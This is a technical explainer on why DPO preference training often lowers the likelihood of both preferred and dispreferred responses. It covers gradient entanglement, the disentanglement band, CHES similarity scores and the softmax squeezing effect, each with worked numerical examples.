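The change in each response's log-probability depends on its own squared gradient norm and on the inner product of the two gradients. In the example, both arrows have a squared norm of 5, and their inner product is 4. If $\eta w$ is 0.01, the preferred response gains 0.01 nats and the dispreferred one loses 0.01. The SFT step of the same size raised the preferred response by 0.05 nats and the dispreferred one by 0.04, so moving backwards along the dispreferred arrow cancels 0.04 of the 0.05 nats the preferred response would have gained.

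Subtracting one change from the other gives the growth of the margin:

$$\delta^+ - \delta^- \approx \eta w\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order a DPO step on a single pair always widens the margin, unless the two gradients are identical. But the dispreferred response becomes less likely only if

$$g^+ \cdot g^- < \|g^-\|^2$$

and the preferred response becomes more likely only if the inner product is below $\|g^+\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues derived these conditions in 2024 and gave the name gradient entanglement to the dependence of each response's change on the other's gradient. Jian and colleagues reach the same condition for plain probabilities in *Stable Preference Optimization*. Their formula multiplies each change by the response's current probability, which alters the size of the change but not its sign.

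### Three cases with the same cosine

Dividing the inner product by the two norms gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine is 0.8. The table below keeps the cosine at 0.8, varies only the norms and gives all changes in units of $\eta w$.

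| Preferred norm | Dispreferred norm | Inner product | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 | 1.6 − 4 = −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 − 1.6 = +2.4 | 1.6 − 1 = +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | +0.4 |

The margin grows by 1.8 whether the dispreferred gradient is twice as long as the preferred one (norms of 2 and 1) or half as long (norms of 1 and 2), so the loss improves by the same amount. But the dispreferred response becomes less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. Only the case with equal norms makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely, and the margin grows most slowly there.

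At this cosine, the dispreferred response becomes more likely if the preferred gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the dispreferred one, and the preferred response becomes less likely if the dispreferred gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the preferred one. This threshold is one divided by the cosine, so it is 2 at a cosine of 0.5 and about 1.05 at 0.95. If the cosine is zero or negative, the step makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, regardless of the gradients' lengths.

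### Why both responses usually fall

The common failure in DPO training is the one in the first row, where the dispreferred gradient is longer and both responses become less likely. The long GPT-2 run ended this way, as did most of the DPO runs on summaries. But on the same TL;DR pairs, Yuan and colleagues saw both log-likelihoods trend upwards in Mistral 7B and downwards in Llama-3 8B, so the direction does not depend only on the text of the pairs.

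*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *AdaDPO* (2026) try to explain why the dispreferred gradient would be longer by comparing the loss's derivatives with respect to the two responses' probabilities, as *3D-Properties* does. *AdaDPO* gives an example in which the preferred response has probability 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02, and concludes that the training signal on the dispreferred response is five times stronger.

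The factor of five again comes from measuring changes in absolute probability, and it overstates the difference. Suppose that the two responses are single tokens, that a third token holds the remaining 0.88 of the probability, and that training can change each token's score freely. A DPO step then raises the preferred score and lowers the dispreferred score by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 0.0092 nats and the dispreferred token's falls by 0.0108, about 1.2 times as much. With free scores, the preferred token always rises and the dispreferred one always falls, whatever their probabilities. Both can fall together only because a real network computes their scores from shared parameters.

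*InfoPO* (2025) comes closer by analyzing the gradient with respect to the parameters. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. InfoPO concludes that the dispreferred gradient becomes extremely large as the response's probability approaches zero, and that it lowers the preferred response's probability through the tokens the two responses share. "Extremely large" is an overstatement, because the gradient of the probability shrinks as well. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has norm $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The norm is 0.07 at $p = 0.95$, 0.71 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.34 at $p = 0.05$, and it never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

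So surprising tokens have longer gradients than expected ones, but the difference levels off. A response the model predicts confidently should have a short gradient, and a response full of unlikely tokens should have a long one. The Baichuan results support this only moderately. In five of the eight runs, the solution that began with the lower log-likelihood per token moved further. In the other three, the dispreferred solution moved further even though it started out more likely.

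Training itself may account for some of the remainder. As the preferred response becomes more likely, its gradient tends to shrink, and as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, its gradient tends to grow. If both gradients start with a norm of 1 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the preferred response gains 0.2 and the dispreferred one loses 0.2. If the norms later reach 0.85 and 1.15, the inner product is 0.782 and the changes become −0.06 and −0.54. The preferred response is now becoming less likely, although the loss function and the cosine are the same.

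Jian and colleagues' small Qwen model followed this pattern: the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose slowly and then declined. But this is only a tendency. In the Mistral run on summaries, the log-likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses rose most clearly towards the end of training, when this argument implies a fall.

### Weighting the two gradients separately

DPO gives both gradients the same weight. A loss can also give them different ones, for instance by adding a term that rewards the preferred response on its own. Chen, Wu and colleagues point out that any loss computed from the two log-likelihoods produces a step of the same form:

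$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-), \qquad d^+ = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi^+}, \qquad d^- = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi^-}$$

They call $d^+$ and $d^-$ incentive coefficients. The model and the pair determine the two gradients at each step, and the choice of loss enters only through these two numbers. The first-order changes become

$$\delta^+ \approx \eta\left(d^+\|g^+\|^2 - d^-\, g^+ \cdot g^-\right), \qquad \delta^- \approx \eta\left(d^+\, g^+ \cdot g^- - d^-\|g^-\|^2\right)$$

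Assume that both weights and the cosine $\rho$ are positive. Dividing by $d^-$ shows that the directions depend only on the ratio $r = d^+/d^-$. The preferred response does not fall if $r$ is at least $\rho\,\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, and the dispreferred response does not rise if $r$ is at most $\|g^-\|/(\rho\,\|g^+\|)$. Together these give a range that Chen, Wu and colleagues call the disentanglement band:

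$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Both responses fall when the ratio is below the band, and both rise when it is above. If the gradient norms are 1 for the preferred response and 2 for the dispreferred one, with a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses fall, as in the table. A ratio of 2 would change the preferred response by 2 − 1.6 = +0.4 and the dispreferred one by 3.2 − 4 = −0.8. If the norms are swapped, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.625, and both responses rise under DPO. If the norms are equal, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.25. DPO's ratio is then near its centre, so the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls.

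At the centre of the band, $d^+/d^-$ equals the ratio of the dispreferred norm to the preferred norm, which is 2 in the case with norms of 1 and 2. The two pushes, $d^+ g^+$ and $d^- g^-$, then have equal length. The centre is also the safest point, because the norms, and for many losses the weights too, fluctuate from batch to batch, and from there $d^+/d^-$ can rise or fall by a factor of 1.25 before it reaches an edge.

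Putting too much weight on the preferred response raises the dispreferred one as well. With gradient norms of 1 and 2, a weight ratio of 3 raises the preferred response by 1.4 and the dispreferred one by 0.8. Above a ratio of 4, the dispreferred response gains more than the preferred one, so the margin shrinks. To first order, a single DPO step cannot shrink the margin. SFT on the preferred response is the extreme case, with no weight on the dispreferred one. Here it would raise the preferred response by 1 and the dispreferred one by 1.6, because the dispreferred response has the longer gradient.

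How much room there is depends on the cosine. The table keeps the norms at 1 and 2.

| Cosine | Lower edge | Upper edge | Upper edge divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 1.02 |

When the cosine reaches 1, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ at most in length. Every combination of them lies on one line, and a step along that line makes both responses more likely or both less likely. The band shrinks to the single ratio at which the weighted gradients cancel and neither probability changes. So reweighting can help only to the extent that the gradients differ in direction, which depends on what the responses have in common.

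### Optimizers, batches and other pairs

All of this describes one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Developers almost never train that way.

Most training runs use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This can change the direction of the step. In the example with arrows (2, 1) and (1, 2), suppose recent gradients have been three times as large for the northern parameter as for the eastern one. Adam then moves a third as far along the north–south axis, so the direction changes from (1, −1) to (1, −⅓). The preferred response changes by 2 − ⅓ = +1.67 and the dispreferred one by 1 − ⅔ = +0.33, so both become more likely. The margin still grows, because rescaling each parameter's step by a positive amount cannot make it shrink. Adam's momentum can make it shrink, because it carries over part of the direction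 of earlier steps, which came from other pairs.

Batches cause a larger complication. Pairs that share a step also share its effects, and a dispreferred response moves with every other pair's gradients as well as its own. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the gradients of another pair's responses and $w'$ is that pair's weight, its contribution is

$$\eta w'\,(g^- \cdot h^+ - g^- \cdot h^-)$$

before averaging over the batch. Suppose a pair's own effect on its dispreferred response is −2.4, as in the case with norms of 1 and 2, and that each of the other 31 pairs in a batch of 32 adds just +0.1. The others add up to +3.1, and the dispreferred response becomes more likely even though its own pair pushes it down.

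Such indirect effects cause most of the change in the probabilities of a pair's responses during a run. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so one epoch in batches of 32 takes about 2,000 steps, and each pair is used in only one. A pair outside the training set changes only through indirect effects. Yuan and colleagues measured their summaries on such pairs, so other pairs' gradients produced all the movement they saw.

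The single-pair formulas can still describe a run if the pairs resemble each other. When all the pairs in a batch have equal weight, as they do at the start of DPO, the formulas hold for the batch's average log-likelihoods, with average gradients in place of individual ones. Averaging cancels what is specific to each pair and keeps what the pairs share, so the cosine between the average gradients may differ a lot from the cosine within any one pair. The average is also a poor guide to an unusual pair. A step on a batch of ordinary questions could make the dispreferred responses less likely on average while making the one harmful answer among them more likely.

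### Band positions in real training runs

The band follows from arithmetic for an ideal small step, so measuring it in real runs mainly tests whether the argument still holds despite the complications above. Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the band and both log-likelihoods while training Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch each. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with batches of 32. To save computation, they estimated the gradient norms from the layers nearest the output, after checking on Mistral-7B that this gave nearly the same band as the full gradients.

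Besides DPO, they compared IPO, which steers the margin gain towards a fixed target; SimPO, which divides log-likelihoods by length; TI-DPO, which weights tokens by importance; and CPO, which adds an imitation term for the preferred response. DIL-BCE and DDRO use separate terms for the two responses instead of a shared margin. The table gives the positions for runs without correction.

| Loss | Model | Weight ratio relative to the band | Log-likelihoods |
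|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Pythia-410M | Repeatedly below | Both fall |
| DPO, IPO, SimPO, TI-DPO | Pythia-2.8B | Often at or below the lower edge | Both fall for long stretches |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Fluctuates around the band | Preferred drifts down slowly |
| SimPO | Pythia-410M | Close to the band, drifting to its edges | Mixed |
| CPO | Pythia-410M | Near or above the upper edge | Both rise |
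| CPO | Pythia-2.8B | Moves towards the upper edge | Both rise |
| DDRO | Pythia-2.8B | Visibly outside | Not the textbook outcome |

DIL-BCE did best in the paper's main comparison. Its ratio stayed well inside the band, and the dispreferred response became less likely while the preferred one stayed about as likely as before.

The DPO rows also show that the dispreferred gradient was longer than the preferred one for much of the training in the Pythia runs, as in the first of the three cases. DPO's ratio is fixed at 1, so it can fall below the band only if the whole band is above 1. That happens when the dispreferred gradient is more than 1/cosine times as long as the preferred one.

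The cosines were typically positive and below 1, so there was a band to aim for, but a low cosine did not guarantee a good outcome. CPO had a wide band because its cosine was small, but its imitation term kept pushing the preferred response up after the weight from the margin had shrunk, and its ratio climbed to the upper edge or past it. Separating the terms for the two responses did not keep DDRO inside the band on Pythia-2.8B.

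Chen, Wu and colleagues describe the observed directions as largely consistent with the band, most visibly in the smallest model. They compare curves rather than count how often the condition predicted the right direction, so its accuracy is hard to quantify. They offer their equations as a guide to the direction of movement, not as a forecast of exact trajectories. In some runs, the dispreferred response fell and the preferred one held steady only after an initial period.

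Stronger evidence comes from rescaling the two gradients during training to keep the ratio near the centre of the band. With this change, the log-likelihood of the dispreferred response more often fell while that of the preferred one held or rose, across several losses and models. CPO on Mistral-7B was a partial exception. Both log-likelihoods still fell together for short intervals, even though the ratio was close to the centre and mostly inside the band.

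## Why the two gradients overlap

The gradients of two responses to the same prompt usually have a positive inner product because the responses have much in common. Two sets of instructions for braiding hair, for example, are in the same language, cover the same steps and use many of the same words, so a parameter change that makes one more likely tends to make the other more likely too.

Researchers widely attribute the falling likelihood of preferred responses in DPO training to similarity between the preferred and dispreferred responses, but they mean different things by "similarity". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured it with different metrics. *DPO-Shift* (2025) refers to similarity in meaning. Pal and colleagues (2024) observed that preferred responses became less likely when the edit distance, the number of token changes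 that turn one response into the other, was small.

### Pairs that differ in one token

Yuan and colleagues worked out what a DPO step does to a pair in which the preferred response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the dispreferred one has "negative" in place of "positive".

The opening words, "It has a", follow the same text in both responses, so their gradients are identical and cancel in $g^+ - g^-$. *TAB-PO* (2026) notes that DPO therefore has no direct way to correct the model if it gives one of these shared tokens too low a probability.

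A shared opening raises the cosine between the two gradients because it adds the same amount to their inner product and to both squared norms. Suppose the opening adds 20 to each, and its gradient is perpendicular to both gradients at the differing word. If those two gradients have squared norms of 0.9 and an inner product of −0.1, the overall cosine is 19.9/20.9, or 0.95. The preferred response's log-probability still rises by 20.9 − 19.9 = 1, and the dispreferred response's falls by 1, in units of $\eta w$. A cosine near 1 is therefore harmless when it comes from a shared opening like this one. If the opening's gradient is not perpendicular to the step, both responses gain or lose the same extra amount, and Yuan and colleagues expect this to matter more when the opening is long.

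At the differing word, "positive" and "negative" are alternatives for the same position. If the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens and training adjusts only its last layer, the cosine between the gradients of two of these tokens is $-1/(M-1)$. This is always negative, so training makes the preferred token more likely and the dispreferred token less likely.

After the word where the two responses differ, their gradients only partly cancel. "Sentiment based on my judgement" appears in both responses but follows different text, so its gradients are similar but not equal. Yuan and colleagues model this by using one set of adjustable scores at each position for both versions of the sentence. Following Pal and colleagues, they also assume that the model gives each later token a higher probability after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. Under these conditions,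 every later token of the preferred response becomes less likely.

The table applies their calculation to both responses. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 and "negative" 0.4. Each later token has probability 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the dispreferred one, and a single alternative token has the remaining probability.

| Position | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred |
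|---|---|---|
| Before the difference | 0 | 0 |
| At the difference | 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = +0.90 | −1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.10 |
| Each later token | −0.06 | −0.24 |

The preferred response gains 0.90 at the word where the two responses differ and loses 0.06 at every token after it, so it becomes less likely overall once more than 15 shared tokens follow that word. The dispreferred response becomes less likely however many shared tokens follow.

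The dispreferred response can become more likely if the assumption is reversed, so that later tokens are more probable in the dispreferred response than in the preferred one. If each later token has probability 0.6 in the preferred response and 0.9 in the dispreferred one, it gains 0.24 in the preferred response and 0.06 in the dispreferred one. With 19 or more such tokens, the gains in the dispreferred response outweigh its loss of 1.10. The original assumption is plausible if the model has just imitated the preferred responses in SFT, but less so if the model itself wrote the dispreferred responses.

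Using one set of scores for both contexts is also a strong simplification. If the scores after "positive" and after "negative" were independent, DPO would raise the probability of every later token in the preferred response and lower the probability of every later token in the dispreferred one. A real network falls between these two cases because it uses the same parameters in both contexts but can produce different scores in each.

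### Sentiment labels in four formats

Yuan and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 small. They took tweets with clearly positive or negative sentiment, such as "1 week to my Birthday!", and paired the correct label with the opposite one. After SFT, they ran DPO with the labels in four formats.

| Format | Preferred response to a positive tweet | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Soon negative, and stays so |
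| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Positive, and higher than with the short suffix |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Examined token by token |

The preferred response became more likely only in the single-token format. It became less likely with the short suffix and even less likely with the long one, as the theorem predicts. Yuan and colleagues drew a heat map of the cosines between individual tokens of one pair in the format with a prefix and a suffix. The cosine between "positive" and "negative" was below zero. The cosines between identical tokens in matching positions were much higher, and some were close to 1.

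The order of these results supports the shared-token explanation, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient condition held in both suffix formats. The first-order formula therefore predicted that the preferred response would become more likely, but they found that it became less likely. They suggest that the approximation was too loose. Other pairs in the run may also have contributed to the drop, because every response within a format ended in the same words.

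Matching words is a crude way to find overlap. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong arithmetic answer whose error is the digit "2". The correct answer also contains a "2", but as a different operand, so an earlier method that compares tokens without their context treats the error as shared content and penalizes it less. *GAW-PO* instead computes the inner product between each dispreferred token's gradient and the gradient of the preferred response, and weakens the penalty for tokens where this product is high. On Olmo-3-7B, this raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 0.97 points over DPO. The gain suggests that token-level inner products contain information that DPO doesn't use, although benchmark scores don't measure which responses became less likely.

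### Prediction errors and hidden embeddings

Responses can overlap in meaning as well as in wording. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which one gradient step on a pair of responses barely changed the likelihood of an unrelated third response. The paper calls the effect on related responses "semantic spillover" and suggests that it could cause likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely while the loss improves.

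The last layer of the network shows how words and context combine. From the text so far, the model computes a vector called the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, the unembedding, which does not depend on the text. The inner product of the two is the token's score. Stacking the unembeddings gives a matrix $W$, and the gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to $W$ is

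$$(e - p)\,h^{\top}$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to all tokens, and $e$ is a list with a one for the token that actually comes next and zeros elsewhere. Their difference is the prediction error. For the $k$-th token of the preferred response and the $l$-th token of the dispreferred one, the inner product of the two gradients is

$$\underbrace{(e^+_k - p^+_k)\cdot(e^-_l - p^-_l)}_{\alpha^-_{kl}} \;\times\; \big(h^+_k \cdot h^-_l\big)$$

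The first factor, $\alpha^-_{kl}$, depends on the tokens and how well the model predicted them. It is never negative when the two tokens are the same. Suppose "judgement" has probability 0.6 in one response and 0.7 in the other, with the same single alternative in both. The errors are (0.4, −0.4) and (0.3, −0.3), and their dot product is 0.24. If the probability is 0.99 in both, the dot product is only 0.0002, so shared words that already have high probability contribute almost nothing. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) points out that confidence alone does not determine the overlap. The sign of the first factor also depends on which tokens the responses contain, and the second factor depends on how similarly the model represents the text before them.

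Yuan and colleagues' results mainly concern the first factor. Razin and colleagues built their theory around the second.

### The theorem for whole responses

Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can adjust directly. In a real network, the embeddings come out of shared weights, and a change that moves one moves many others. The simplification removes those links and leaves the unembedding matrix as the main connection between different contexts. For a single pair whose responses start with different tokens, and for very small steps, the preferred response's log-likelihood then changes at the rate

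$$w\Big[\,m + S + \sum_{k,l}\alpha^{+}_{kl}\,\big(h^+_k\cdot h^+_l\big) \;-\; \sum_{k,l}\alpha^{-}_{kl}\,\big(h^+_k\cdot h^-_l\big)\Big]$$

The factor $w$ is the positive weight of the pair in the DPO step. The term $m$ is never negative and raises the likelihood of the preferred response. $S$ compares the unembeddings of the two responses' first tokens with each other and with those of other tokens, and it can be negative. The first sum runs over all pairs of positions within the preferred response, with error products $\alpha^+_{kl}$ defined like $\alpha^-_{kl}$. The last sum pairs each position in the preferred response with each position in the dispreferred one, and its positive terms lower the likelihood of the preferred response.

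The term $S$ explains an apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues, who prove that the preferred response always becomes more likely when both responses are single tokens. Their theorem assumes that the hidden embeddings are fixed, and Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token cannot become less likely under that assumption. When training also changes the embeddings, the preferred token can become less likely, and it did in experiments with real models.

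### The CHES score

The error products lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that on average just over 69% of them were positive, across three models and two datasets. They set them all to one and dropped $m$ and $S$, which leaves a score that needs only the hidden embeddings:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big(\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{l} h^-_l\Big) \;-\; \Big\|\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

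The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score sums the embeddings of each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition for that response, with summed embeddings in place of gradients.

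Suppose each response has two tokens and the embeddings are two-dimensional. The first embedding is (1, 1) for both responses, since the model computes it from the prompt alone. The second is (1, 0) for the preferred response and (0, 1) for the dispreferred one, so the totals are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The score is the inner product of the totals minus the squared length of the preferred total, or 4 − 5 = −1, so the preferred response should become more likely.

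Setting the error products to one discards information about which tokens the responses contain, so two responses that give opposite answers in similar contexts can score as high as two that agree. Nearly a third of the products were not positive, so only a test on real pairs could show whether the simplified score was useful.

### Sorting real pairs by their score

Razin and colleagues ran that test with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and the human-labelled part of AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES score and picked five groups of 512, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained the model on each group separately, using one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1, and measured the average change in the preferred responses' log-likelihoods.

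On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell more, or rose less, with every step up in score percentile. Preferred responses in the highest-scoring groups became much less likely, while those in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. AlpacaFarm gave similar results, as did a repeat with IPO.

They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, adjusted for length, and the inner product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses. Neither predicted the falls in the likelihood of preferred responses. In almost every group, these responses became more likely, and the few falls were small.

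This rules out edit distance as a general explanation, but it may still be a cause in near-identical pairs. Pal et al. and Yuan et al. studied pairs that differ by about one token. Responses in UltraFeedback come from various language models and usually differ in most positions, so even the pairs with the smallest edit distances may be much less similar than those.

The runs were also very short, since a group of 512 pairs in batches of 32 gives 16 training steps. Short runs suit a theory about the immediate effect of small steps, but they provide little evidence about the later stages of a long run, when the embeddings and probabilities have changed.

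### The effect of length

In the highest-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often much longer than the preferred one. For example, one of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs, about making a messy fishtail braid, had a preferred response of 268 tokens and a dispreferred response of 564. One of Llama-3-8B's, a word problem about birdhouses, had 210 and 425. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response tended to be longer.

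This happens because hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly the same direction, whatever the text. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive. Every additional token in the dispreferred response therefore tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where all embeddings are the same vector of length one, and the responses have $n^+$ and $n^-$ tokens, the score reduces to

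$$n^+\,(n^- - n^+)$$

The braiding pair would then score 268 × 296, or 79,328, from its lengths alone.

A longer response also tends to have a larger gradient, because its gradient sums over more tokens. DPO makes both responses less likely when the dispreferred response's gradient is large enough, so token counts alone might have ordered the five groups nearly as well as CHES did. Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance and last embeddings but not with the difference in length, so their test cannot separate the CHES explanation from the length explanation.

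They also define a version that corrects for length by dividing the first term by $n^+ n^-$ and the second by $(n^+)^2$. In the two-dimensional example, this gives 4/4 − 5/4 = −0.25. If the dispreferred response doubles in length and its total becomes (2, 4), the ordinary score rises from −1 to 3, but the corrected score stays at −0.25.

The corrected version does reflect the content of the responses. Razin and colleagues applied it to pairs of responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had given to unsafe prompts. Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. The researchers used this version to filter training data for safety.

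### Later uses of the score

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried CHES filtering on ordinary preference data. They scored UltraFeedback pairs, kept 50% or 90% of them, and trained an SFT version of Llama-3-8B with DPO. They then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. One of these, the length-controlled win rate, corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

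| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on the 50% kept by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO on the 90% kept by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |

Filtering produced a worse model than plain DPO, although smaller training sets may explain part of the loss. Scoring 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 minutes for the training itself. These results count against CHES as a general filter, but they do not test whether it predicts falls in the preferred responses' likelihoods, because win rates do not measure those changes. Such falls may do little harm in ordinary instruction data, where many different answers are acceptable.

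Pang and colleagues also found that two common notions of a "similar" pair can disagree, since two equally good responses can have little in common. Pairs with smaller gaps in quality ratings tended to lie further apart in the vector space of a separate embedding model, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The two-factor formula is also used in NTHR, a method by Deng and colleagues that reduces the penalty on some tokens of incorrect answers in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, NTHR uses the alignment of hidden states and prediction errors to estimate how the tokens' gradients interact.

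### What follows for the dispreferred response

CHES predicts only how the preferred response's likelihood changes. Swapping the two responses gives a matching estimate for the dispreferred one, which is the inner product of the two totals minus the squared length of the dispreferred total. A positive value means the dispreferred response becomes more likely. The table gives both estimates for the two-dimensional example.

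| Lengths | Preferred total | Dispreferred total | CHES | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 | +1 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Dispreferred twice as long | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | 3 | −3 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Preferred twice as long | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | −12 | +12 | 8 − 5 = +3 |

A positive CHES score thus goes with a large fall in the likelihood of the dispreferred response. In the last row, where the score is lowest, the dispreferred response becomes more likely. A developer who kept only the pairs with the lowest uncorrected scores would protect the preferred responses, but might select pairs in which DPO makes the dispreferred response more likely. This inference relies on the same simplifications as CHES, and Razin and colleagues report only how the likelihood of the preferred responses changed in their percentile test.

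Similar embeddings also help to explain how pairs for other prompts can raise a dispreferred response. In the set of 1,000 prompts that Razin and colleagues checked, every inner product between two prompts' embeddings was positive, for all three models. Suppose the training data prefer "No" to "Yes" for a dangerous request and "Yes" to "No" for a harmless one. Through the unembedding matrix, the dangerous pair changes the log-probability of "Yes" on the dangerous request by

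$$-\eta w\,\big(1 - p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the embedding of the dangerous request, and the probabilities are the model's for that request. The harmless pair contributes the same expression, but with a plus sign and $h \cdot h'$ in place of $\|h\|^2$, where $h'$ is the harmless request's embedding. If the two embeddings have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, each harmless pair cancels 80% of the dangerous pair's effect. If all pairs are weighted equally and there are two harmless pairs for every dangerous one, "Yes" becomes more likely on the dangerous request, unless changes to the hidden embeddings separate the two requests.

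## Where the removed probability goes

DPO often makes both responses in a preference pair less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so other outputs must gain whatever the two responses lose. After training on a factual question, the gain may go to an equally good wording of the preferred answer. After safety training, it may go to a harmful answer that appears in none of the pairs.

### Pushing against one token

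Training that lowers the probability of an unlikely output tends to raise the probability of the output that was already the most likely and lower that of nearly all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. The softmax function causes it, so it occurs even in a simple classifier.

Consider one position in a response, where token $i$ has score $s_i$ and probability $p_i$. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the scores is the prediction error $e - p$ from the previous section. Training against token $y$ moves the scores the opposite way. With a step of size $\lambda$, they change by

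$$\Delta s_y = -\lambda(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta s_i = +\lambda\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

The score of $y$ falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them rises the most. The softmax then divides by a new total, so a token whose score rose only a little can still lose probability.

Suppose tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and the step has size 1. A push against D raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.90, 0.07 and 0.02 and lowers D's by 0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change gives 2.214, 0.075, 0.020 and 0.004, which sum to 2.313. Dividing each result by this sum gives the third column of the table.

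| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.885 |
| B | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

D's probability was only 0.010 before the push, yet A's rises by 0.057. About 85% of that gain comes from B and C, which the push did not target, and B's probability falls by more than half. A second step of the same size raises A's probability to 0.983.

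The push against A has a much milder effect. A's score falls by only 0.10 because the model already gave A a high probability, and the other three tokens each become 10% to 17% more likely.

### Guarantees and trends

Only two parts of this pattern always hold. The token that training pushes against becomes less likely, and the most likely of the other tokens becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland prove both for any starting probabilities and any step size, in a classifier where training changes only the last layer.

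The rest are trends. Among the other tokens, likely ones tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose. More of them lose when the model has concentrated its probability on few tokens, and when the target is already unlikely. For a small step, all of this follows from one condition: a token $i$ other than the target $y$ gains probability exactly when

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The squared probabilities in the example sum to 0.815. With D as the target, the threshold is 0.805 and only A exceeds it, so only A gains. With A as the target, the threshold is −0.085, so every other token gains. The threshold is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the target is unlikely, because less is subtracted from that sum.

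The removed probability does not always go entirely to the most likely token. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, the threshold for a push against the last token is 0.365, so the top two tokens both gain. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the other tokens share the gain equally.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated these cases with a classifier of 50 classes. When all classes had similar probabilities, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When a handful of classes were likely, pushing down the most likely one moved its probability mainly to the others in that handful. But pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised only the most likely class and lowered every other, including several that had been fairly likely. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens,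 so they expect a noticeable effect even at small learning rates.

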